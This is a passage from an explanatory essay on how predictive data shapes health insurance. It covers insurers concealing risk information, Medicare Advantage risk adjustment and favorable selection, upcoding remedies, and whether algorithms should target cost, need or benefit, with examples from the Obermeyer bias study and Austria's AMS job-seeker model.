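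The insurer could design different policies for each case, but a careful customer could then work out from the policies which case was true. High-risk customers would then know their risk and be tempted by any cheap partial policy meant for low-risk ones. To prevent this, the insurer would have to give high-risk customers a better deal on full cover and make the partial policy less generous. It does better by offering the same full policy in both cases, which is why it offers few contracts. Customers then expect bills of $4,000 whatever their habits, and the insurer can charge all of them $4,000 plus the most they would pay for certainty.

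Customers who reason well limit how much the insurer can hide. Suppose there is an equally likely third case, in which all the indulgent people are vulnerable and none of the disciplined ones are. Indulgent people then have expected bills of $7,000, and disciplined people $1,000. If the insurer offered a single policy in all three cases, indulgent customers would expect to cost $5,000 and disciplined ones $3,000, so customers could again learn something about their costs from their habits. The insurer does best to use one policy for the first two cases and reveal the third. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove that the insurer's best strategy is generally to hide the correlation completely over one range of values and disclose it fully over the rest.

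Customers who cannot draw such conclusions fare much worse. If they believe whatever the insurer tells them, it will tell them the opposite of the truth. In the third case, it would say that disciplined people are the vulnerable ones. Disciplined customers, who cost $1,000, would then buy a lot of expensive cover, while indulgent customers, who cost $7,000, would buy little. If customers ignore the policies on offer and keep their original beliefs, the insurer still earns more on average than it would without its data, though not in every case.

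According to *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026), two remedies help careful customers but have opposite effects on the market as a whole. One is competition from ordinary insurers that lack the data. Customers gain because they can go elsewhere, and under fairly mild conditions people buy more insurance and the total gain rises, although the informed insurer earns less. The other is to make the insurer publish what it knows. Customers gain, but the insurer loses more than they gain, because low-risk customers who could have had full cover now get only part of it. This is another example of the Hirshleifer effect, since secrecy had preserved full insurance, although the insurer had kept all the benefit. Disclosure should help more when customers would otherwise be deceived.

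The model has not yet been tested against data. It predicts that if customers infer nothing from the policies on offer, those with the most cover will be the least likely to claim. But the same pattern appears when cautious people buy more insurance and take better care of themselves, so finding it would not prove that insurers exploit what they know. The insurer in the model also profits from costly and cheap customers alike, so it has no reason to avoid anyone it can charge enough.

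### The solidarity argument

Stone's argument rests on what members of a community owe one another, rather than on what people would choose for themselves before they knew their risk, and it applies to people whose illness is already known. She made it in a 1993 article that contrasted mutual aid with the actuarial principle that "each person should pay for his own risk", as Jost (2012) recalls in *A Mutual Aid Society?*.

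Under what Stone calls the logic of solidarity, a community decides in advance which needs deserve help and guarantees to meet them for every member. Medical care is one of these needs because people must be healthy to learn, work or do almost anything else. Since people mostly do not choose their illnesses, care should go to those who need it, whatever they can pay. Contributions may be equal or rise with income, but should not depend on how much care a person is likely to use. By this standard, health insurance exists to cover costly people, and an insurer that avoids them defeats that purpose.

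Insurers promoted a different idea of fairness. One of their advertisements showed a construction worker on scaffolding with the question, "If you don't take risks, why should you pay for someone else's?" The American Prospect accepts that people should pay their own way for many things, but argues that insurance always moves money from people who don't suffer a loss to people who do. It adds that insurers remove most of this sharing when they divide customers into small groups with nearly the same risk.

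That last point is too strong. In the data Handel and colleagues used, medical history and other information available beforehand accounted for only about 24 percent of the variation in yearly costs. People in the same risk group could still share the uncertainty that remained. Finer groups do remove protection against a known, lasting illness, and that protection matters most to Stone. *Personalizing solidarity?* similarly argues that insurers have always had to sort people into groups to calculate risk, so sorting changes who shares with whom without ending solidarity. This is a fair description of private insurance, but it does not help someone whose group consists of other very sick people.

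Prediction may also weaken political support for shared insurance. The philosopher Lisa Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, discusses a book by Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm, who argue that people support public insurance partly because they don't know whether they will need it. Once people can learn that they are low-risk and prove it to an insurer, they have a reason to leave the shared pool. Herzog notes as a counterexample that the Affordable Care Act extended shared insurance in the United States when data about individuals was already plentiful. She suggests that better data might even strengthen solidarity by showing that people choose little of their risk.

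### When information prevents losses

In Hirshleifer's example, the corn owners could do nothing about the harvest. When he changed the example so that they could choose what to produce, public information became valuable because everyone could stop investing in a crop that would fail. A medical prediction can be valuable in the same way if it leads to treatment that reduces a person's losses.

In the example of the person with $20,000, treating high-risk people early might reduce their expected loss by $500 each, after the cost of treatment. If everyone still pays the same premium, it falls by $250 and each person keeps $15,250. If insurers set premiums by predicted risk, a person keeps either $19,000 or $11,500. Before they know which, that prospect is worth about $14,782 to them, less than the $15,000 they kept without any prediction. Someone who expects insurers to see the result therefore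 has a reason to refuse a useful test. Treatment would have to save about $842 per high-risk person before people gained from a prediction that also set their premiums. With a shared premium, they gain from any saving that exceeds the cost of making the prediction.

It also matters who holds the information. In Hirshleifer's example, someone who secretly knows that a crop will be worthless keeps investing in it because others will still buy the claims at the old price. The health plan with a flat payment is in a similar position. It can gain $1,600 by helping a costly member or $36,000 by losing one, so it is unlikely to use its private prediction to get that member treated. The patient and the doctor have more reason to use the prediction that way.

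High premiums can encourage prevention, as they may for homeowners at the edge of a forest, but in health care they can reduce it. Stone points out that high premiums leave the people most likely to develop a serious illness least able to afford insurance that would pay for monitoring and early treatment. She reports that 29 percent of US dialysis patients sometimes went without their drugs because of the cost, which averaged $114 a month. In the United Kingdom, where patients paid less than $8, under 6 percent did. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of price, but it is consistent with other research she cites on charges to patients.

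Some insurers try to encourage prevention by offering discounts to members who do not smoke or who have healthy blood sugar. Stone objects that these discounts amount to higher premiums for everyone else. Her objection is weaker for smoking, since a discount might persuade some people to quit. A discount for healthy blood sugar goes largely to people who were never likely to have diabetes, and it leaves people with the disease less money to treat it.

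## The case for paying more for costly people, and what happened in Medicare

Unlike discounts and surcharges, risk adjustment changes what the insurer receives for a member, not what the member pays. In the opening example, a health plan that received a flat $10,000 for a member who cost $46,000 gained $36,000 by losing that member. When it received $46,000, it gained nothing. Supporters of risk adjustment conclude that plans avoid costly members because of the payment, not the predictive model, since a plan gains by avoiding members only if it is paid too little for them. If payments matched expected costs, the plan would do best to use the same model to find members it could help.

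Medicare has tested this idea on a large scale. In 2004 it began paying Medicare Advantage plans according to their members' diagnoses. The plans had 34.9 million members in 2025, and MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay them $615 billion in 2026.

### From diagnosis to payment

Medicare works out the payment for each member in four steps:

1. The plan reports the member's diagnoses to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital or a face-to-face visit and the medical record supports it.
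2. CMS sorts the diagnoses into condition categories, which are groups of related illnesses with similar treatment costs. Some illnesses have several categories that differ in severity, and only the most severe one counts.
3. CMS adds up the weights of the member's categories and of characteristics such as age, sex and disability. It estimates these weights from traditional Medicare, where it can see how much people with each diagnosis cost in the following year. The sum is the risk score, and an average person scores 1.
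4. Medicare multiplies the risk score by the plan's base rate, which depends mainly on the plan's own bid for covering an average person.

Suppose a plan's base rate is $12,000 a year, and the formula gives a 76-year-old woman 0.45 for her age and sex, 0.25 for diabetes and 0.50 for stage 4 kidney disease. (These weights are invented.) Her risk score is 1.20, so the plan receives $14,400. If her doctor also recorded stage 3 kidney disease earlier in the year, that diagnosis adds nothing to her score.

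Before 2004, Medicare paid insurers mostly by age, sex and a few similar facts about each person. These explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's yearly costs, and the formula that replaced them explained 11 percent. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier reviews which concluded that insurers could predict at least 20 to 25 percent. Nobody can predict most of the variation, and a payer need not adjust payments for that part. But insurers could apparently predict about twice as much of the variation as the new formula explained.

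### When the plan predicts better than the payer

Suppose the payer now sends the plan $46,000 for each of the 100 members who cost that much on average. With a better model, the plan can tell which half will cost $30,000 each and which half will cost $62,000. The care program from the opening example still costs $3,000 per person and cuts medical costs by 10 percent.

| The plan's yearly result on one member, at a payment of $46,000 | Expected cost $30,000 | Expected cost $62,000 |
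|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | +$16,000 | −$16,000 |
| Runs the care program | +$16,000 | −$12,800 |
| Loses the member | $0 | $0 |

The plan again gains more by avoiding costly members than by helping them. It would gain $16,000 by losing a member who costs $62,000, but only $3,200 by helping one. The program also does the most good for these members, since it only breaks even on the others.

Risk adjustment has still removed most of the incentive. Under the flat payment, the plan could gain $3.6 million by losing all 100 costly members, and now it can gain $800,000 by losing 50 of them. But risk adjustment has also made some sick people very profitable. The plan makes $16,000 on a $30,000 member, four times what it made on a healthy member under the flat payment. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003 and later worked in private equity, explained the attraction of sick patients at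 a 2011 conference: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

### Medicare plans after 2004

Brown and colleagues argued that, for this reason, risk adjustment might not save the government money. In their example, a third of people are healthy, a third have cancer in remission and a third are in chemotherapy. The payer knows only whether someone has cancer. A plan can attract a particular group through advertising or benefits, but picking out the healthier cancer patients costs more than picking out people without cancer.

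| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit if the payer sends 8 for everyone | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Profit if the payer sends 5 without cancer and 9.5 with it | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

With the flat payment, the plan recruits healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each (8 minus 5). With risk adjustment, the plan recruits people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. The plan still earns less than under the flat payment because recruiting costs more. Whether risk adjustment raises the overpayment depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. If the two groups of cancer patients cost 7 and 12, it lowers the overpayment to 2.5.

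Brown and colleagues used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare beneficiaries a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical claims. Private plans did not report their members' costs, so the researchers used people's last year in traditional Medicare to compare those who then switched to a private plan with those who stayed. The data included somewhat more than 1,500 switches.

Before 2004, switchers cost $2,847 a year less than people who stayed, and this difference hardly changed after the reform. But the difference in their risk scores, which had been 0.305 lower for switchers under the new formula, shrank by about a third. So plans were enrolling people with higher scores who were no more expensive. Given their scores, switchers now cost over $1,200 less, relative to stayers, than they had before the reform.

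Brown and colleagues also compared death rates, which they had for everyone in the survey. In any year, members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die than people in traditional Medicare. The old formula accounted for about three-quarters of this difference before 2004, but the new one accounted for less than 30 percent of it afterward. In dollar terms, this change implies that overpayment from selection rose by $317 per member a year. The paper's better-known figure, a rise equal to about 9 percent of average spending, includes general payment increases the government granted at the same time.

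One result suggests how this might have happened. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in a single category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. An insurer that knew about the difference could have advertised to these women. But Brown and colleagues had no records of what insurers knew or did, and they wrote that they could not say definitively what the mechanism was.

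### A larger sample and a different answer

Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2014), in *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?*, repeated the central test on a 20 percent sample of Medicare claims from 2001 to 2011. They excluded people with disabilities, people in institutions and people who also had Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes), because the plans available to some of these groups had changed at about the same time.

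They confirmed that switchers became cheaper relative to their risk scores while Medicare was phasing in the new formula, but the effect did not last. In 2001 and 2002, switchers cost $284 a year less than stayers with the same score. From 2006 to 2010 the difference was $320, statistically indistinguishable from the earlier one. But Medicare did not yet use this score to pay plans in 2001 and 2002. It based payments largely on age and sex, and switchers cost $1,964 less than stayers of the same age and sex. On this evidence, selection that the payments did not correct for fell by more than four-fifths.

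The timing also makes it less likely that plans were deliberately picking people who cost less than their scores predicted. Medicare phased in the new formula, giving it 30 percent of the weight in setting payments in 2004, 50 percent in 2005, 75 percent in 2006 and 100 percent from 2007. A person expected to cost $14,000 might bring a plan $8,000 under the old formula and $20,000 under the new one. The plan would have lost $2,400 on this person in 2004, broken even in 2005, and gained $3,000 in 2006 and $6,000 in 2007. Yet this kind of selection rose when it was least profitable and fell back as it became more profitable.

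Brown and colleagues had a possible explanation for the decline after 2006. By 2007 Medicare was paying plans 13 to 14 percent more than traditional Medicare would have cost, even for a random group of members. When nearly everyone is profitable, a plan has less reason to spend money on sorting people. This doesn't explain the rise in 2004.

Other measures support Newhouse and colleagues. They summarize a 2012 study by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse that compared all members of private plans with everyone in traditional Medicare, not just people who switched. From 2001 to 2003, the share of people who rated their own health fair or poor was over 20 percent lower in private plans. By 2006 and 2007 it was 5 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in use of medical care narrowed from 18 percent to 8 percent.

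Risk adjustment may not be the only cause of the improvement. Until 2006, members could leave a private plan at the end of any month, so someone with a new diagnosis could quickly return to traditional Medicare, which would take on the cost of their care. Medicare then began to stop members from leaving for part of the year. Newhouse was a director of Aetna, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, and disclosed this in the paper. But his group's sample was much larger, and its results are better evidence of what happened to most older members.

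The same group had earlier obtained revenue and cost figures from one private plan for 48 conditions or combinations of conditions. Profit margins differed by as much as 160 percentage points across these conditions, which gave the plan a strong reason to attract some patients and avoid others. But its mix of patients was almost the same as in traditional Medicare. The plan may have been selecting people within each condition. Though this is only one plan, it shows that a large incentive does not always lead to visible selection.

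### Costly members who leave

These studies mostly concern people entering private plans. Park, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Service-level Selection*, also looked at people leaving them, using the same national survey as Brown and colleagues. They agreed that selection at entry had shrunk. Before the reform, people who left a private plan for traditional Medicare had cost on average $1,431 a year more than members who stayed. In 2007 to 2009, they had cost $5,269 more. Half as many people left, but their total extra cost was higher because the average had risen so much.

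Park and colleagues attributed this to copayments, the fixed amounts members pay when they use a service. A plan gains most by making a service expensive when people can predict that they will need it and those who use it tend to lose the plan money. Someone who needs regular home care, for example, will compare what plans charge for it, whereas hardly anyone chooses a plan with a broken leg in mind. After adjustment for inflation, average copayments for ambulances more than tripled, those for home care doubled, and those for hospital stays rose by over a third. By an earlier index of these two properties, plans have reason to restrict all three services. Copayments for outpatient X-rays and outpatient hospital care, which rank lower on the index, fell by 15 percent.

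Service-level selection would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of intent. The average number of plans rose from 481 to 2,843 between the two periods, and the new ones were often of a different type, so the averages compare different sets of plans. The lock-in may also have changed who left by discouraging members with minor complaints from leaving. The later figures on leavers come from only 131 cases, and members reported part of their spending themselves. Park and colleagues estimate that the departures saved plans $5.2 billion over three years, but this estimate treats $4,996 per leaver as the result of strategy.

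Dialysis charges are another reason to be cautious about inferring from copayments that plans are trying to avoid costly patients. According to MedPAC, private plans roughly broke even on the medical costs of patients with kidney failure in 2018, before administrative expenses. By 2023 Medicare was paying the plans 12 percent more than these patients' care cost. Yet in 2022 most plans still charged members 20 percent of the price of dialysis, the highest share allowed. If plans set this charge to drive dialysis patients away, we would expect it to fall as the patients became profitable.

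### Why a perfect score can leave an incentive

*Beyond Statistics* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) showed that plans could still gain by selecting whom they enroll even if the payer's formula missed nothing. A risk score predicts what people cost under one insurance contract, but some people would change their use of care more than others under a different one.

The evidence comes from Medicare's drug coverage between 2007 and 2009. Members paid an average of 34 cents of each dollar of drug costs until their yearly total reached a certain limit, and 93 cents after that. Many cut back on prescriptions just as they reached the limit. Those who did were more often men, and were younger and healthier than the general trend would predict. But their risk scores were as expected for people with that much spending, so the scores did not distinguish people who respond to price from those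 who do not.

Einav and colleagues model a person's spending as λ + ω(1 − *q*), where λ is the care the person would buy at full price, ω is the extra care they would use if it were free, and *q* is the share they pay themselves. Suppose Dora has a λ of $9,200 and an ω of $1,000, while Erik has a λ of $6,000 and an ω of $5,000. When patients pay 20 percent, each uses $10,000 of care, so a score that perfectly predicts spending under that contract is the same for both. Under a private plan that makes patients pay half, Dora uses $9,700 of care and Erik $8,500, so the plan pays $4,850 for her and $4,250 for him. If the payer gives the plan the average, $4,550, for each of them, the plan gains $300 on Erik and loses $300 on Dora.

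More data on traditional Medicare cannot correct this, because nobody there is covered by the private plan's contract. The payer would need a model of how people behave under different contracts. The effect is probably modest for most people. When Einav and colleagues simulated other drug contracts, the large majority of people kept roughly the same cost ranking, and the changes were concentrated where the price changed. They did not measure whether insurers take advantage of these changes.

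Similar problems arise when the reward is a good rating. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart bypass patients, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 3 percent chance of dying, but the surgeon can see that the real chance is 9 percent. The surgeon can protect a good rating by not operating. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) used national data on Medicare heart patients and found that bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients after the report cards appeared. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Because surgeons help decide who has an operation, the shift toward healthier patients is more direct evidence of avoidance than a change in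 who joins a health plan.

### The dispute over today's overpayment

MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion of this to favorable selection, which raises payments by about 11 percent, and $22 billion to the way plans record diagnoses. (Without these two effects, plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than traditional coverage.)

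Researchers at Humana, a large seller of Medicare Advantage plans, dispute the method behind MedPAC's selection estimate. Their paper, *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, July 2026), estimated that selection had raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 percent from 2020 to 2022. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's 2025 method, they got 8.2 to 8.8 percent for the same years. MedPAC's published figures were 10 to 15 percent.

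Both methods compare people who switched from traditional Medicare with people who stayed. They divide each group's average cost by its average risk score, using the switchers' costs from before the switch. If the result for switchers is 95 percent of the result for stayers, a plan paid by the score receives 1/0.95 times what the switchers would have cost, an overpayment of about 5.3 percent. Both methods also allow for the tendency of such differences to shrink over time.

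The dispute is mainly about the other two-thirds of members, who had never been in traditional Medicare or had not been in it long enough. MedPAC had no cost data for them. It assumed they resembled switchers who had joined in the same year and had died or survived over the same period. It also drew on studies of what people had cost before they turned 65. One of these studies found that, after adjusting for risk, people who later chose a private plan had cost 12 percent less than those who chose traditional Medicare.

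Bozzi and colleagues instead used records of the care that plans had provided. Because these records contain no prices, the researchers used those of traditional Medicare. They then compared switchers with other members inside the private plans.

| 2022 | Monthly cost at a risk score of 1 | Share of traditional Medicare | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare (inferred) | $782 | 100% | |
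| Switchers | $755 | 96.6% | 3.6% |
| Other members | $729 | 93.3% | 7.2% |
| All members | $739 | 94.5% | 5.8% |

This approach has the advantage of using data on the people in question, but their recorded care also reflects what the plan did, such as refusing a treatment or adding diagnoses to their files. Bozzi and colleagues tried to remove such effects by adjusting for the type of plan and for local costs. Without these two adjustments, their estimate rises by 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points, which is about the whole difference between their result and their reproduction of MedPAC's. MedPAC's method is also sensitive to the choice of characteristics on which it matches people. When Bozzi and colleagues added age to them, the 2022 estimate fell from 8.6 to 5.6 percent.

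MedPAC checked its overall result by comparing the saving it implies with those found in other studies. Taken at face value, plans' bids imply that plans provide medical care for 28 percent less than traditional Medicare. After correcting for selection and coding, MedPAC puts the saving at 18 percent. Three recent studies found savings of 12 to 16 percent, although two of them used small, unrepresentative samples. If the selection effect were half as large, the corrected saving would be roughly 22 percent, further from what these studies found. The comparison somewhat supports MedPAC's estimate, but it is an indirect test.

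Everyone who wrote the Humana study works for the company, which would lose revenue if Congress cut payments because of favorable selection. MedPAC has no such financial stake, but it has long argued for lower payments. The two sides agree that favorable selection exists but disagree about its size. If the 5.8 percent estimate were right for 2026, favorable selection would still cost Medicare about $30 billion.

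Neither estimate shows that plans avoid anyone. Some members may cost less than their scores predict because they dislike going to the doctor. Newhouse and colleagues point out that patients with several illnesses see more doctors, so a plan's limited network is more likely to exclude one of theirs. Such patients may prefer traditional Medicare even if no plan is trying to avoid them. Plans also need networks to bargain over prices. MedPAC lists benefit designs that deter patients for whom plans are underpaid among the possible causes, but it cannot say how much they contribute.

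### The price of paying by diagnosis

Because diagnoses determine the payment, plans have a reason to record as many as they can. For the 76-year-old woman in the example, another condition with a weight of 0.10 would bring the plan $1,200 more a year, whether or not she received treatment for it. Recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise the payment is called upcoding. Some of the additional diagnoses are fraudulent, but others are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to write down.

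MedPAC estimates that risk scores for plans' enrollees in 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. To compensate, CMS reduces all plans' scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law requires, which leaves them about 4 percent too high. The uniform cut also penalizes plans that record few additional diagnoses, while eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent too high in 2024.

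CMS has also revised the formula to make it less sensitive to coding, and phased in the new version between 2024 and 2026. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied both versions to 2021 data and found that the new one lowered average risk scores by 5.8 percent, with large differences between insurers. MedPAC had projected a total overpayment of 20 percent for 2025, but has since lowered that figure to 17 percent and now projects 14 percent for 2026. About half of the drop from 20 to 14 percent therefore comes from re-estimating 2025. MedPAC attributes the drop mainly to the completed revision and to new data showing slower growth in plans' risk scores.

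### Narrowing what is left

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate formula. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) presents Franklin, a model that uses the same diagnosis codes and demographics as CMS's current formula and is three times as accurate. If a payer could distinguish the $30,000 members from the $62,000 ones, it could pay correctly for each group, and the plan would have nothing to gain from avoiding either. But insurers can use machine learning too, and they have their own members' detailed cost records and can take account of income and ethnicity, which Medicare's formula leaves out. A better formula reduces the incentive to avoid costly members only if it narrows the difference between what the payer and the plan can predict. It also does nothing about upcoding if it relies on the same codes.

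A payer can also look for groups its formula underpays and correct for each one. The Netherlands has one of the most elaborate formulas in the world, yet *Selection Incentives in the Dutch Basic Health Insurance* found that end-of-life spending can still contribute significantly to predictable losses on some groups.

If the payer cannot put such a group into the formula, for example because it knows the group only from a survey, it can use constrained regression. Ordinary regression sets the formula's weights to minimize the squared errors across the whole population. Constrained regression does the same, but requires total payments for the group to equal the group's total costs.

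Suppose 40 of the 50 members who cost $62,000 and 10 of the 50 who cost $30,000 have a certain diagnosis. Under an ordinary regression, the plan receives $55,600 for each person with the diagnosis and $36,400 for each person without it, the average cost of each group. The plan then loses an average of $10,240 on a $62,000 member, down from $16,000. With the constraint, the payments become about $72,700 and $19,300, and the average loss disappears. Einav and colleagues credit Glazer and McGuire (2000) with the idea that payments should rise more steeply than predicted costs to discourage cream-skimming.

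The correction works only on average. The 10 costly members without the diagnosis now lose the plan about $42,700 each, so a plan that can identify them has more reason to avoid them. Recording the diagnosis is also worth about $53,300 to the plan, compared with $19,200 under ordinary regression. Constrained regression therefore suits a payer that worries more about plans discouraging a whole group, for instance through their choice of hospitals, than about predictions for individuals or upcoding.

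Another remedy is for the payer to share extreme costs. Suppose it reimburses 80 percent of a member's costs above $50,000, and funds this by lowering its payment for each of the 100 costly members from $46,000 to $41,200. The plan's loss on a member who costs $62,000 falls from $16,000 to $11,200. This doesn't require better prediction, and it also protects plans against bad luck. But it weakens the plan's incentive to help. The care program saves $6,200 on such a member, and the plan would keep only $1,240 of that, less than the $3,000 the program costs.

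Finally, the payer can limit the share of revenue a plan may keep. Medicare requires private plans to spend at least 85 percent of their revenue on medical care and improving its quality. In the original example, a plan that received the flat payment and lost all 100 costly members would have kept 40 percent of its revenue, so this rule would take away most of the gain. But a plan that received $46,000 for each costly member and lost only the 50 who cost $62,000 would keep about 10 percent, and the rule would not affect it. Insurers that own clinics can also pay those clinics generously and count the payments as medical costs. MedPAC warns that plans may understate their profits this way.

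## The case for predicting need or benefit instead of cost

Risk adjustment changes what an institution earns from a person but not what the model predicts about them. Another proposal is to predict need or benefit instead of cost and to offer help to people with high scores, so that the prediction can serve their interests.

### Cost, need and benefit

Suppose a health plan has one opening in a program where a nurse visits patients at home and coordinates their treatment. Farid has hemophilia and reliably takes a very expensive drug. Gina has five chronic illnesses, all far advanced, but she rarely sees a doctor, so she costs little. Hugo has three chronic illnesses and has just come home from the hospital with a list of new drugs that confuses him.

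| | Expected cost next year | Chronic illnesses | Hospital days the program would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | $60,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Gina | $12,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Hugo | $25,000 | 3 | 6 |

Farid gets the place if the plan ranks people by expected cost, Gina if it ranks them by present need, and Hugo if it ranks them by expected benefit.

Benefit is the hardest of these to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing two outcomes for the same person: *Y*(0) without the program and *Y*(1) with it. If *Y* is the number of days in the hospital, a ranking by risk uses the expected value of *Y*(0), and a ranking by benefit uses the expected value of *Y*(0) − *Y*(1). Hugo might spend 10 days in the hospital without the program and 4 with it. The plan will see only one of these numbers, so it has to estimate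 the other from similar patients, ideally in a trial that assigns places at random.

Most institutions skip this step and train a model on all their past records, whether or not the people in them received help. If half of the patients like Hugo had been in the program, the records would show an average of 7 days. A model trained on those records would underestimate Hugo's risk if the program ended.

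Benefit also needs a definition. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe a school that can help some of its students pass a final exam. The school trains a model to predict which students the help will work for, and admits those students. This maximizes the number who pass, but it ignores how much each student gains from passing. Rosenfeld and Xu would have the school maximize the average of *w* × *u*, where *u* is what a student gains and *w* is the weight the school gives that gain. A school that wants to favor its worst-off students can give them a larger *w*. Liu and colleagues likewise accept that an institution may have good reasons to put the neediest first even if others would benefit more, but they want it to make that choice openly.

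### An algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals that run care programs usually assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, and many also assume that the most expensive patients are the sickest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) tested the second assumption on one of the most widely used commercial algorithms for choosing patients for these programs. Industry estimates suggest that health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

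The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3 percent of scores for its program and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 percent.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

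The bias came from choosing cost as the target. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance from care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes contribute to this difference. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore understate how sick Black patients are.

To measure the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, it measures the disparity but not what a new model could achieve.

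A second experiment is a better guide to how the choice of target affects a model, because the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. One target was avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target of the model | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3 percent |
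|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. But none of these models predicts benefit, which Obermeyer and colleagues treat as a separate and harder problem.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84 percent lower. The researchers hoped to build the change into a later version of the product.

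It is less clear how far the rest of the industry has followed. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues still described widely deployed tools as predicting cost, though they did not count how many do. They attribute this to the data health systems have, rather than to naivety. Much of it is collected for billing, so cost is readily available.

### Whether the programs work

*Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (Maisog, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar model for even more expensive patients, those who will cost more than $250,000 in the next 12 months. It was built so that nurses and other staff could intervene early. Only 16 in 10,000 members cost that much, but they account for 9 percent of spending. The team, from the data company Blue Health Intelligence, started with 6,006 variables covering past bills, diagnoses and conditions in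 each member's ZIP code, and kept 255. At the setting that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model found a third of the very expensive members, and 30 percent of the members it flagged were very expensive.

Maisog and colleagues estimate that a plan with a million members could save a net $7.3 million a year by enrolling the 500 with the highest scores in a program, which would reach 199 true high-cost cases. But they didn't measure the program's effect. They assumed that it would cost $10,000 per person enrolled and cut the costs of the 199 people, about $414,000 each, by 15 percent. The plan would break even with a cut of about 6 percent. Even that may be hard to achieve, because cancer was the most common source of the costs, and much of the spending may be on treatment that nobody would want to prevent.

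Obermeyer and colleagues write that people widely consider care programs effective at improving health and reducing costs. But they also report that the programs do not reduce every kind of cost. The programs work mainly by preventing crises that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. For their own analysis, the researchers had to rule out a large effect of the hospital's program on measures such as blood pressure within the year. Doing so made their comparison of Black and White patients more reliable, but the lack of a large effect is not encouraging for the program, unless its benefits take longer to appear or come as fewer emergencies.

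The evidence from education is stronger but mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which school students would drop out found weak effects or none.

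### Austria's three groups of job seekers

Help does not have to go to the people with the worst predictions. From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that estimated each job seeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), lists the model's inputs, which included age, sex, education, health problems, caring duties, career history and the regional job market. The model sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects.

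The AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people with low prospects would have kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures but not to expensive specialized training.

This plan makes sense if expensive training does the most for people in the middle. But the model predicted who would find work, not how much training would help them. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of a job from 10 to 30 percent and another's from 50 to 60 percent. The first person gains twice as much, but the AMS would have been more likely to exclude them. An earlier pilot described by Liu and colleagues did estimate benefit. It gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best program for each job seeker, but the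 caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

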